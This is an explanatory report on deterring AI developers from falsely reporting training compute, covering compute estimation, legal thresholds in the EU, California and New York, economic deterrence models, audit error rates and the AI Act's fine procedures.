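# Detection, penalties and audits: deterring false reports of AI training compute

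## What is a false compute report, and who has to report?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under several recent laws, a developer whose model passes a compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union or 10^26 in California and New York, has extra duties to disclose information and manage risks. Regulators largely rely on developers to report this number, because developers hold the records of their training runs.

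A developer makes a false compute report when it gives a compute figure, or implies through a claim or silence that a model stayed below a threshold, and knows or should know that this is wrong. The developer saves the cost of the duties if nobody notices and risks a penalty if somebody does. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the size of the penalty, the chance of detection and how the regulator chooses whom to check. No sanction for a false compute figure is on public record, so the evidence on deterrence has to come from economic theory and from fields with a longer history of false reports: tax, pollution, workplace safety, cartels and accounting fraud.

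### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Take an invented run on 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip whose peak speed the Commission puts at 989 trillion FLOP per second. The run lasts 35 days, or 3.02 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

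10,000 × 3.02 million × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This cluster passes 10^25 on its thirtieth day. It would need about 293 days to reach 10^26.

The other method estimates compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. For large language models of the dense transformer type, compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (fragments of text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens also comes to 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

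The number of chips and the hours they ran are matters of record, but their utilisation is less certain. In one of the European Commission's examples, a developer has published a figure of 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the estimate would be a fifth lower.

Under the guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, particularly anything that directly updates its parameters. This includes fine-tuning after the main run and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, even if some of the data is discarded. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100. The guidelines exclude model evaluations, exploratory research that only teaches the staff something, and the training of a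 "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. These exclusions are reasonable, but they mean that a developer can report the wrong total, by mistake or deliberately, by misclassifying some of the work, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Why laws use thresholds, and what they trigger

Legislators use training compute as a proxy for capability because they want to cover the most capable models without testing every model first. The European Commission explains that it uses compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily, though it concedes that the proxy is imperfect. Developers can also usually tell before a large run begins whether it will cross a threshold, because they set aside chips well in advance. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) give a further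 aim, to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The table summarizes the main rules. Its EU entries are based on the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and its American entries on the California statute and the amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Training compute | Where | What crossing the line triggers |
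|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | EU | Likely status as a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model: technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
| More than one third of the original model's compute, spent by another firm on modifying it | EU | The modifying firm takes on a provider's duties, limited to its own changes |
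| More than 10^25 FLOP | EU | Presumed systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| More than 10^26 operations | California, New York | Status as a frontier developer: a public transparency report for each new frontier model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| More than 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million | California, New York | Status as a large frontier developer: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |

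Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. A low threshold catches developers well behind the frontier. For them, the duties are probably a heavier burden relative to what the model earns, so they are more tempted to falsely report compute below the threshold.

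### Who has to file a number

In the EU, the "provider" must report. This is the company that develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

A provider must report a model's training compute to the European Commission only if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*), the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider should therefore estimate its compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission; otherwise, it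 should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute use throughout the model's development. The notice should give the estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit it through EU SEND, the document platform the guidelines prescribe.

Providers don't have to send a notice for models below 10^25 FLOP. The compute information for these models is in the provider's technical documentation, which according to the European Commission covers computational resources and energy consumption. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for GPAI models, on request. Providers of free and open-source models below the threshold may not have to keep this documentation, so some models may have no official record of their compute.

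A developer that wants to hide that a model has crossed the EU's compute threshold will therefore usually not file a notice. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model as having systemic risk and may fine the provider for the missing notice. Not filing does not delay the provider's legal duties, which start on the day the model meets the condition for systemic risk rather than the day the Commission designates it.

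A provider can also file a false notice. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it must show this. The Commission will consider, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants the exemption therefore has a reason to report 1.1 × 10^25.

California, by contrast, does not require developers to state compute in their transparency reports. The report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add risk summaries, but these don't include compute either. Compute does determine whether a company is a frontier developer, but the company itself judges whether it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that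 crosses it and keeps quiet publishes no transparency report, so it never has to state a false number. A company with billions in sales and a model at 9 × 10^25 operations has no obligations under these provisions, because the revenue test for large developers applies only to frontier developers.

New York copied most of this. The governor signed the amended act on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The earlier version also used compute to decide which developers were "large", but the amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Legislature added one filing that California's transparency rules lack, a disclosure statement that large frontier developers must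 submit to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew at least every two years. The statement must include names, addresses, owners and contact persons, as well as "all the information required by the office", so the office could require a compute figure without new legislation. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 also uses the 10^26 threshold, though its filing duties may differ.

The EU also counts compute slightly differently from California and New York. The two states include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, but their definitions do not mention synthetic data. An honest developer could therefore calculate a lower total for California than for the EU.

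### Honest, careless and deliberate figures

The Commission could receive no notice of the run on 10,000 chips, whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for at least three different reasons.

In one case, the engineers plan for 33% utilisation, estimate 9.9 × 10^24 and conclude that they are under the 10^25 threshold, but the chips then run at 40%. The estimate was wrong but honest, and it stays honest only until the developer learns otherwise. If the developer sees the higher rate in the logs on day 10, it knows that the model will cross the threshold, and the notice is due by day 24, before the run has reached 10^25.

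In another case, the developer used a quarter of the total compute to generate private synthetic data and kept a tenth of that data. The person who compiles the figure counts only the compute for the samples that were kept, and gets 9.3 × 10^24. Nobody meant to deceive, but the guidelines cover this situation and a competent reader would have caught the error. The figure is careless, and it counts as a false compute report because the developer should have known it was wrong.

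In the last case, the logs are accurate and the managers have read them. They record the final ten days of training as exploratory research, which lowers the reported total to 8.5 × 10^24. Those ten days updated the parameters of the model that went on sale, so the compute belongs in the total. The managers know this, which makes the false report deliberate.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider may use any estimation method as long as the result is, in its "best judgement", accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The provider should also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin is measured from the reported figure, so the true total may be up to 1.3 times that figure. The ratio of true to reported compute is the understatement factor, which is about 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 in the three histories. If a model's true total is between 10^25 and 1.3 ×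 10^25, its estimate can be within the margin and still fall below the 10^25 threshold.

A developer that knows its total is 1.2 × 10^25 might deliberately write down 9.9 × 10^24 and cite the margin as a defence. Read literally, the wording comes close to allowing this. But the Commission's stated reason for the margin is that precise estimates are difficult to obtain, and a developer that already has a precise figure has no such difficulty. The threshold in the Act also stays at 10^25 whatever the margin, and the guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The defence would probably fail if an internal document showed that the developer knew the real total. Without such a document it might well succeed, and the careless figure of 9.3 × 10^24, which falls just inside the margin, might also pass.

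The American definitions contain no error margin. California and New York forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Both states exempt a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A sincere but unreasonable statement does not qualify, so carelessness can be enough for liability under these clauses. It is much less clear whether a claim about compute counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

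### From training run to sanction

A compute figure, true or false, goes through the same steps:

1. Train. The developer reserves chips and carries out the run, which leaves records of hardware, hours and utilisation.
2. Estimate. The developer turns those records into a total and decides what to leave out. In the EU a first estimate should come before the main run, with updates as training goes on.
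3. File. The developer notifies the Commission, enters the compute in its documentation or, in the American states, publishes the reports of a frontier developer. It may also file nothing, which implies that no threshold was crossed.
4. Possible check. The AI Office may ask for the documentation, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also evaluate models itself, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. Outsiders can attempt their own estimates, with wide error.
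5. Possible sanction. If the check exposes a false figure and the authority can prove it, the Commission can fine the provider or restrict the model's access to the market. In California and New York the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of the reporting duties.

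## When does a penalty deter a false report?

Most economic work on when a gamble such as a false compute report is worth taking goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and resources. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. This account probably fits a company weighing the cost of a legal duty against the risk of skipping it better than it fits many of the crimes Becker had in mind.

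### The deterrence condition

Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Y is what the offender gets from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the value the offender puts on each outcome. The formula becomes simpler for a developer that cares only about the average amount of money it will end up with, which economists call being risk-neutral. If the gain is G and the sanction is F, a false report is worth G − pF on average, compared with zero for an honest one. Honesty is at least as good a choice when

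pF ≥ G, or equivalently F ≥ G / p

Suppose a developer saves €10 million by filing a false report and has a 20% chance of being punished. To deter the false report, the penalty must be at least €10 million / 0.2 = €50 million.

This version assumes that the developer keeps the gain even after the authority proves the report false. Sometimes the authority can take the gain away as well, for example by confiscating the profit or ordering the developer to carry out the evaluations it skipped. The developer then enjoys G only if it escapes, so the false report is worth (1 − p)G − pF, and honesty is at least as good when

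F ≥ G(1 − p) / p

With the same numbers, the sanction must be at least 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = €40 million. The two answers always differ by G, because a developer that hands back its €10 million gain and pays €40 million loses the same €50 million as one that keeps the gain and pays a €50 million fine.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the developer keeps a €10 million gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain |
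|---|---|---|
| 50% | €20 million | €10 million |
| 20% | €50 million | €40 million |
| 5% | €200 million | €190 million |
| 1% | €1 billion | €990 million |

Taking back the gain therefore helps a lot when detection is likely, but very little when it is unlikely. Recovering all of it is also hard. An authority can make a developer write the missing risk assessments a year late, but it can't undo the advantage of having released a model months before a rival. It is safer to set the fine on the assumption that the developer keeps the gain.

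*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the version in which a caught cheat loses the gain to audits of AI training. In its setting, a client pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the provider did the work. The provider seals its training records, and an auditor then picks some of the training steps at random and runs them again. If the auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance of picking a false one is 5% when one step is false, about 23% when five are and about 41% when ten are. For cheating to lose money on average, the provider's loss on detection must be more than 19, 3.38 or 1.45 times its gain, respectively. Xia and colleagues calculated these ratios but did not measure whether such losses deter anyone, and they assume that the client can collect.

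The detection percentages apply only when somebody carries out an audit. If the client audits one job in four, the chance of exposing a single false step drops from 5% to 1.25%, and the required ratio rises from 19 to 79. In the deterrence condition, p must include the chance that an authority makes a check, that the check exposes the false figure, and that the authority can prove its case and impose the sanction. Delay also increases the fine needed. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year and pays the fine four years after it gains, the €50 million fine in the example has to be about €73 million.

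### The case for a high fine and few checks

The condition depends on p multiplied by F, so an authority can in principle lower one and raise the other. If there are 50 developers and an authority checks ten a year using a check that never misses a false report, it has a 20% chance of catching any given false report. At €1 million a check, it spends €10 million a year, and it needs a fine of €50 million for an expected sanction of €10 million. Checking only one developer a year reduces its spending to €1 million, but the chance of detection falls to 2%, so the fine has to be €500 million to keep the expected sanction the same.

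Becker concluded from this that, if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best to bring the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment to compensate. High fines cost society little beyond the expense of collecting them, because they move money from the offender to the public, while prisons use up resources. He thought the wish to save on police and courts might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals so severely while convicting so few.

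A developer can't pay more than it has, so a fine of €500 million deters a company with €100 million in assets no more than a fine of €100 million, since either would bankrupt it. Deterring this company from a false report that would gain it €10 million therefore requires at least a 10% chance of punishment, which means five checks a year in the example rather than one. This limit mainly affects smaller developers, which also have more reason to report a figure below the threshold.

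Another obstacle is risk aversion, meaning that people or companies would pay to avoid a gamble even if it is fair on average. Becker thought that risk aversion strengthened the case for rare and heavy punishment, because a small chance of a huge fine deters risk-averse people more than a larger chance of a modest fine with the same average. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell start from the same premise in *law, public enforcement of* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008), but find that rare and heavy punishment can leave society worse off.

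Suppose a developer is worth €100 million and losing half its wealth is as bad for it as doubling it is good, which is the case where U is a logarithm. If a false report would gain it €10 million and the chance of punishment is 20%, a fine of about €42 million is enough to deter it, compared with €50 million for a risk-neutral developer. With a 10% chance, about €68 million is enough, compared with €100 million. The expected fine, p times F, falls from about €8.3 million to €6.8 million as the authority makes checks rarer, because a small chance of a large fine deters this developer more than a larger chance of a smaller fine with the same expected value. Polinsky and Shavell count the burden of bearing that risk as a real loss, and it can be larger than the savings on enforcement. Becker's measure of social loss adds up the harm from offences, the cost of enforcement and the cost of punishment,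 but has no separate term for the burden of risk.

Some developers will risk a fine by breaking the rule, and some honest ones will fear being fined by mistake. A company with billions in revenue may be close to risk-neutral about a €50 million fine, but a start-up isn't, and neither is a manager who would lose their job over it.

Proportionality is a legal obstacle to large fines, because legislators cap them and courts compare them with the seriousness of the wrong. A €500 million fine on one developer for a false report that saved it €10 million would be hard to defend if other developers had done the same and escaped only because nobody checked them. Officials and judges may also respond to a very large penalty by demanding stronger proof or settling for less. In that case p falls as F rises, and the authority loses part of the deterrence it sought.

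The risk of error makes this worse. Block and Sidak argued in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence* that, because prosecutors and judges in price-fixing cases sometimes mistake legitimate business conduct for collusion, threatening exorbitant penalties with only a minimal chance of enforcement is a poor use of antitrust resources. Compute reports are open to similar errors, because whether a run was exploratory research or part of a model's training can be a matter of judgement.

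Becker limited punishment because he counted the offender's gain as a benefit to society and weighed it against the harm. On his account, the best number of offences was usually above zero. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, doubted this and asked what evidence there was that society places a positive value on what a murderer or arsonist gains from the crime. Becker's view is easier to defend for compute duties, since skipping a useless evaluation saves real money. But that saving is a reason to change the duty rather than tolerate false reports, because a developer that lies about its compute also leaves the regulator with a wrong picture of which models exist.

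### Why larger understatements need larger fines

Stigler's own objection to uniformly harsh punishment was that it gives an offender no reason to choose a small offence over a large one. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he wrote, the thief may as well take $5,000. The extra discouragement from committing the larger offence is called marginal deterrence. According to Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More*, Stigler introduced the term to economists, though the Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria had written about the idea in the eighteenth century.

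Stigler used Becker's formula to show that if p and f stay fixed while the gain Y grows, the expected value of the offence always rises. A flat fine may deter small offences, but above some size an offence has a positive expected value, which keeps rising as the offence gets larger.

The same thing happens with compute. Suppose a developer gains €20 million for each point by which its understatement factor exceeds 1, so that it gains €4 million at a factor of 1.2 and €40 million at a factor of 3. The gain might grow like this because models further above the threshold need costlier safeguards or earn more. The table compares a flat fine of €50 million with a fine of €120 million per point, both with a 20% chance of punishment.

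| Understatement factor | Gain | Average result under the flat fine | Size of the scaled fine | Average result under the scaled fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | €4 million | −€6 million | €24 million | −€0.8 million |
| 1.5 | €10 million | 0 | €60 million | −€2 million |
| 2 | €20 million | +€10 million | €120 million | −€4 million |
| 3 | €40 million | +€30 million | €240 million | −€8 million |

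The flat fine is harsher than necessary on the small understatement, yet the developer that triples its compute and hides it still gains €30 million. Under the scaled fine, each additional point costs the developer €24 million on average and brings in €20 million, so a larger lie always has a worse expected return than a smaller one. This follows Stigler's general rule that expected penalties should rise with expected gains, so that nobody profits from moving up to a larger offence.

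The more compute a developer used to train a model, the larger the factor by which it must understate that compute to get below a threshold. To fall below the EU threshold, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has to be understated by a factor of just over 1.2, and one trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP by just over 3. A fine that rises with the factor of understatement therefore also rises with how far the model exceeds the threshold. Under a flat fine, a developer that has already decided to hide its next model would have no reason to keep that model small.

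A purely proportional fine has a weakness, though. Legal duties begin all at once at the threshold, so a developer gains something just by reporting a figure below it, however small the understatement. If this adds a lump sum of €5 million to every gain in the table, an understatement by a factor of 1.2 yields €9 million against an expected fine of €4.8 million, so the developer profits. A factor of 2 still yields a profit of €1 million, while a factor of 3 loses €3 million. The proportional fine still favours smaller understatements over larger ones, but it no longer makes honest reporting the best choice. Adding a fixed €25 million (the lump sum divided by p) to every fine restores the results in the table. A sensible schedule therefore has a fixed part for evading the threshold and a part that rises with the understatement.

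The European Commission's 30% margin for estimates creates another gap. If the authority accepts every figure within the margin, a developer at a factor of 1.3 gains €6 million, before counting the lump sum, and expects no fine. Raising the fine for larger factors would not deter that developer.

A higher chance of detection, p, also raises the expected sanction. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger offences more tenaciously, and held that both penalties and the chance of detection should increase with the size of the offence. He noticed that repeated offences complicate this. If each offence independently carries a chance p of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A developer that files five separate false figures, each with a 20% risk of detection, has a 67% chance of being caught at least once. It would do better to make one large false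 report about its most valuable model. If fines don't grow with the understatement, focusing heavily on repeat offenders could push developers towards a single large false report.

### Choosing how much to understate

In Becker's model, an offender either commits the offence or doesn't. In 1972, the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published a model of tax evasion in which the taxpayer also chooses how much income to hide. They treated this choice like an investment decision. Declared income is a safe asset, because the tax on it is certain, while hidden income is a risky one, which yields more if the tax authority doesn't investigate and less if it finds the income and charges a penalty rate above the normal tax rate.

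The same model can describe a developer that decides how far to understate its compute. Keep the gain of €20 million per point of the understatement factor and the 20% chance of punishment, and let the developer keep its gain even if the authority catches it. Let it again be worth €100 million and averse to risk in the way described above. Its best choice then depends on the fine per point:

| Fine per point | Expected fine per point | Best understatement factor |
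|---|---|---|
| €60 million | €12 million | 2 |
| €80 million | €16 million | 1.33 |
| €90 million | €18 million | 1.14 |
| €100 million | €20 million | 1 (an honest report) |

The developer stops understating altogether when the expected fine per point equals the gain per point. This is Becker's condition applied to each point of understatement rather than to the total. If the fine is €80 million per point, raising the chance of punishment from 20% to 25% also makes the developer report honestly, because it raises the expected fine to €20 million per point.

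Risk aversion lowered the fine needed to deter a false report in the yes-or-no version, but here it only limits how much the developer understates. A very small understatement carries very little risk, so even a cautious developer will understate a little if the odds are favourable. A risk-neutral developer facing the same €80 million per point would understate as much as it could.

A wealthier developer would also choose a higher factor. With the same attitude to risk and the same fine of €80 million per point, a developer worth €1 billion would choose a factor of about 4.3, compared with 1.33 for the developer worth €100 million. This somewhat supports fines that grow with a company's size, although the exact numbers depend on the assumed attitude to risk.

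Tax evasion is an imperfect model for compute because each hidden euro of income saves some tax, whereas a small change in reported compute leaves most duties unchanged. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to escape the EU threshold of 10^25 gains nothing more by reporting 5 × 10^24 than by reporting 9.9 × 10^24, unless a figure just below the threshold looks suspicious. If developers behave this way, false figures should cluster a little below thresholds. The tax model fits better when the size of the excess matters, as when a provider above 10^25 argues for an exemption.

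### When honest developers can be punished

So far, an honest developer has had nothing to fear. Real checks can also produce false alarms, for instance because an outsider has overestimated how many chips a developer used. Let p_L be the chance of punishment for a developer that lies and p_H the chance for one that is honest. Lying is then worth G − p_L F on average, and honesty is worth −p_H F. Honesty is at least as good when

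(p_L − p_H) × F ≥ G

A fine deters lying only through the difference between a liar's probability of being punished and an honest developer's. If the two probabilities are equal, no fine is large enough, because telling the truth doesn't reduce a developer's risk of being fined. Stigler made the same point about criminal law, where convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces what a person loses by committing one. Such mistakes had become a standard topic by 1998, when Polinsky and Shavell's survey *Public Enforcement of Law* gave them a section.

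Suppose an authority relies on rough outside estimates of compute and fines every developer that reported a figure below the threshold but whose estimate is above it. It punishes 30% of liars and 20% of honest developers. The gain from lying is again €10 million.

If the authority overlooks false alarms, it will calculate that a fine of 10 / 0.3, or about €33 million, is enough. At that fine, a liar breaks even on average but an honest developer loses €6.7 million, so lying is the better choice. Honesty becomes as good as lying when the fine reaches 10 / (0.3 − 0.2) = €100 million, or €70 million if a detected liar also loses its gain. With a €100 million fine, an honest developer faces an expected loss of €20 million, twice what a liar is trying to save. If 10 out of 100 developers lie, the authority will on average fine 3 liars and 18 honest developers.

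A test can also encourage lying if it flags honest developers more often than liars. Honest training logs tend to be messy, with interrupted runs and failed chips, and invented logs may look tidier. An authority that punishes irregular logs might therefore fine 10% of liars and 20% of honest developers. If lying gains a developer €10 million and the fine is €100 million, liars break even on average and honest developers lose €20 million. With a fine of €200 million, liars lose €10 million and honest developers lose €40 million. Raising the fine thus increases the advantage of lying from €20 million to €30 million.

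Xia and colleagues found a mildly misleading signal in real training data. Their system ranks training steps by how unusual the reported numbers look. The most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had altered the learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the model), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the training update. A random 15% of steps would have included about two of each. Xia and colleagues use the ranking only to decide which steps to check, and reject a record only when re-running the computation gives a different answer.

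Compute authorities could separate suspicion from proof in the same way. Suppose the authority in the earlier example with outside estimates examines the chip records of every developer with a suspicious estimate before it fines anyone. If this second check confirms 90% of the real lies and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms, the chance of punishment falls from 30% to 27% for liars and from 20% to 0.4% for honest developers. The fine needed to deter lying then falls from €100 million to about €38 million, and an honest developer's expected loss falls from €20 million to about €150,000.

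Excusing honest mistakes also lowers p_H. California and New York excuse reasonable statements made in good faith. But liars can plead good faith too, so the excuse may also lower p_L, and it improves deterrence only if it protects honest developers more than it protects liars. Investigations are also costly for honest developers, even those the authority clears. Stigler thought that the cost of enforcement should in principle include reimbursing acquitted people for their defence.

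False alarms also put an upper limit on the fine, because honest developers can leave the market. *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma*, a 2026 draft, works this out for developers that can choose whether to join an international AI agreement. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its ban on text written or edited with language models, so it carries little authority, but its algebra is easy to check. If V is the value of taking part and C is the cost of following the rules, an honest developer takes part only when

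F < (V − C) / p_H

Suppose selling in the EU is worth €15 million to a developer after compliance costs. With a 20% chance of a false alarm, the developer will stay only if the fine is below €75 million. In the same example, deterring false reports takes a fine of at least €100 million, so no fine can both keep this developer in the market and deter it from reporting falsely. With the second check of the chip records, any fine between about €38 million and €3.75 billion does both.

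## What can the EU do about a false compute figure?

The European Commission may fine a developer that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU and files a false compute report. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Article 101* gives the provision's wording as of 27 July 2026.

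Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A developer with €10 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €300 million. One with €20 million in sales could be fined up to €15 million, or nine months of revenue. Article 99, which governs fines on most other companies, limits small firms' fines to the lower of its two amounts, but Article 101 makes no exception for small firms.

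Article 101 doesn't say which event the "preceding" year must precede, which matters a lot for a fast-growing company. In competition cases, the Commission uses the year before its decision. If a developer had €1 billion in sales in the year before it filed a false figure and €8 billion in the year before the Commission's decision, using the later year would raise the ceiling on the fine from €30 million to €240 million.

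### The four grounds for a fine

| What the Commission can fine | How a compute figure could come into it |
|---|---|
| Breaking the Act's rules for providers | The developer sends no notice for a model above 10^25 FLOP, or writes a false total in its technical documentation |
| Ignoring a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | The developer gives a false answer when the AI Office asks about compute |
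| Failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93 | The developer keeps selling a model that the Commission has told it to restrict |
| Refusing access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92 | The developer withholds the model's weights (its trained parameters), which would reveal its size |

In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. In the earlier example, the developer that made an honest estimate did nothing wrong at first, but it became at least negligent if it saw the higher utilisation in its logs and let the notice deadline pass. The developer that miscounted its synthetic data was careless from the start, although it would surely cite the Commission's 30% margin in its defence. The managers at the third developer, who relabelled training as research, acted intentionally.

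The Commission sets the fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and must keep it proportionate and appropriate. It also considers commitments the provider has made to the Commission or in a code of practice. The size of the understatement would most naturally count towards gravity, so understating compute by a factor of 3 could bring a larger fine than understating it by a factor of 1.2.

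The deterrence condition, F ≥ G / p, sets the minimum fine (F) from the developer's gain (G) and its chance of being punished (p). Article 101 mentions neither the gain nor the chance of punishment, though Article 99 lists financial benefits and avoided losses among its factors. The Commission could probably still consider those benefits and losses under Article 101, because fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a fine smaller than the gain would not dissuade a developer. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

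### Where the wording leaves doubt

The easiest case is a provider that knows its model has passed 10^25 FLOP but doesn't notify the Commission, because that breaches Article 52 of the Act.

A false notice is a harder case. The provider in the earlier example, which used 3 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 1.1 × 10^25 to win an exemption, could argue that it met its duty to notify. Article 52 requires the notice to contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, and the reported figure is enough to show that. The Commission could answer that a duty to provide information is a duty to provide true information, but it would be safer to rely on the ground for incorrect information.

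Whether that ground covers a notice depends on how one reads a sentence that begins with failures to comply with a request under Article 91 and continues, after a comma, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second half could cover anything a provider tells the Commission, including a notice, or only replies to requests.

The wording favours the broad reading, because nothing after the comma mentions a request. But the Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, describes providers that "do not properly provide requested information or documents". Mondaq notes that every request under Article 91 must warn the provider of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. This suggests that the drafters meant such answers when they used the same words in Article 101. EU courts also expect companies to be able to foresee a penalty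 from the text of the law, so it would be risky to impose a large fine that depends on how a comma is read.

The EU's Merger Regulation avoids this problem by listing false statements in a notification and false statements in reply to a request as separate grounds for a fine. Until a court settles the meaning of Article 101, the Commission can work around the problem simply by answering every compute notice with a request under Article 91 to confirm the figure and show the calculation. If the provider repeats the false figure, its reply falls under Article 101 on either reading.

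The grounds for fining a provider over a false document depend on how the document reached the AI Office. A provider that records a false total in its technical documentation has arguably not drawn up the documentation the Act requires, so the Commission could fine it for breaking the rules even if nobody had asked for the file. If the provider submits the file in reply to a formal request, the Commission could also fine it for supplying incorrect information. If it submits the file voluntarily, that second ground applies only under the broad reading. The exemption for free and open-source models ends when a model poses systemic risk, so it would not protect a developer that had hidden a total above 10^25 FLOP.

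A false answer to a formal request is the clearest case, but the kind of request the AI Office sends still matters. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a first request, the Commission can send a second, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that one either. A company that replies to the first request with a false number has already supplied incorrect information. At that stage, a developer with something to hide therefore risks less by staying silent than by lying, although its silence will attract attention.

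### The lower ceiling for misleading national authorities

The Act sets a separate, lower maximum fine for companies that mislead national authorities. Under Article 99(5), as Mondaq describes it, the provider of an AI system can be fined up to 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a national authority or a notified body (an organisation that certifies products). An AI system here means a finished application, such as software that screens job applicants, not the general-purpose model underneath it.

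A compute figure would rarely fall under this rule. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The lower ceiling could apply if a company built a recruitment tool on its own model and a national authority asked about that model while investigating the tool. If the company had €10 billion in turnover, it would risk a fine of up to €100 million for a false answer to the national authority and up to €300 million for the same answer to the Commission.

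The higher ceiling for lying to the Commission makes sense as marginal deterrence. Most breaches of the rules for AI systems carry a ceiling of 3%. If a lie can add at most 1%, a company that has already broken a rule may find it worth lying to avoid the larger fine. Article 101 puts the lie and the breach under the same 3% ceiling, but leaves open whether that ceiling applies once or twice to a provider that hid a model and then lied about it. If it applies once, a provider already facing the maximum fine for the hidden model risks no additional fine by lying to investigators.

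### From suspicion to fine

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force twenty days after its publication on 21 July. A case about a false compute figure might go through these steps:

1. Questions. The AI Office can ask for documents, and the Commission can use its other investigative powers, before it formally opens proceedings.
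2. Access to the model. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can decide to evaluate the model. Its decision has to specify the technical means of access and a deadline.
3. Opening of proceedings. The Commission starts a case that may end in a fine.
4. Preliminary findings. The Commission tells the provider what it believes went wrong. The provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file.
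5. Decision. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

The Commission may ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the evaluation. The Commission may send independent experts, but it must first consider any ties they have had to the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

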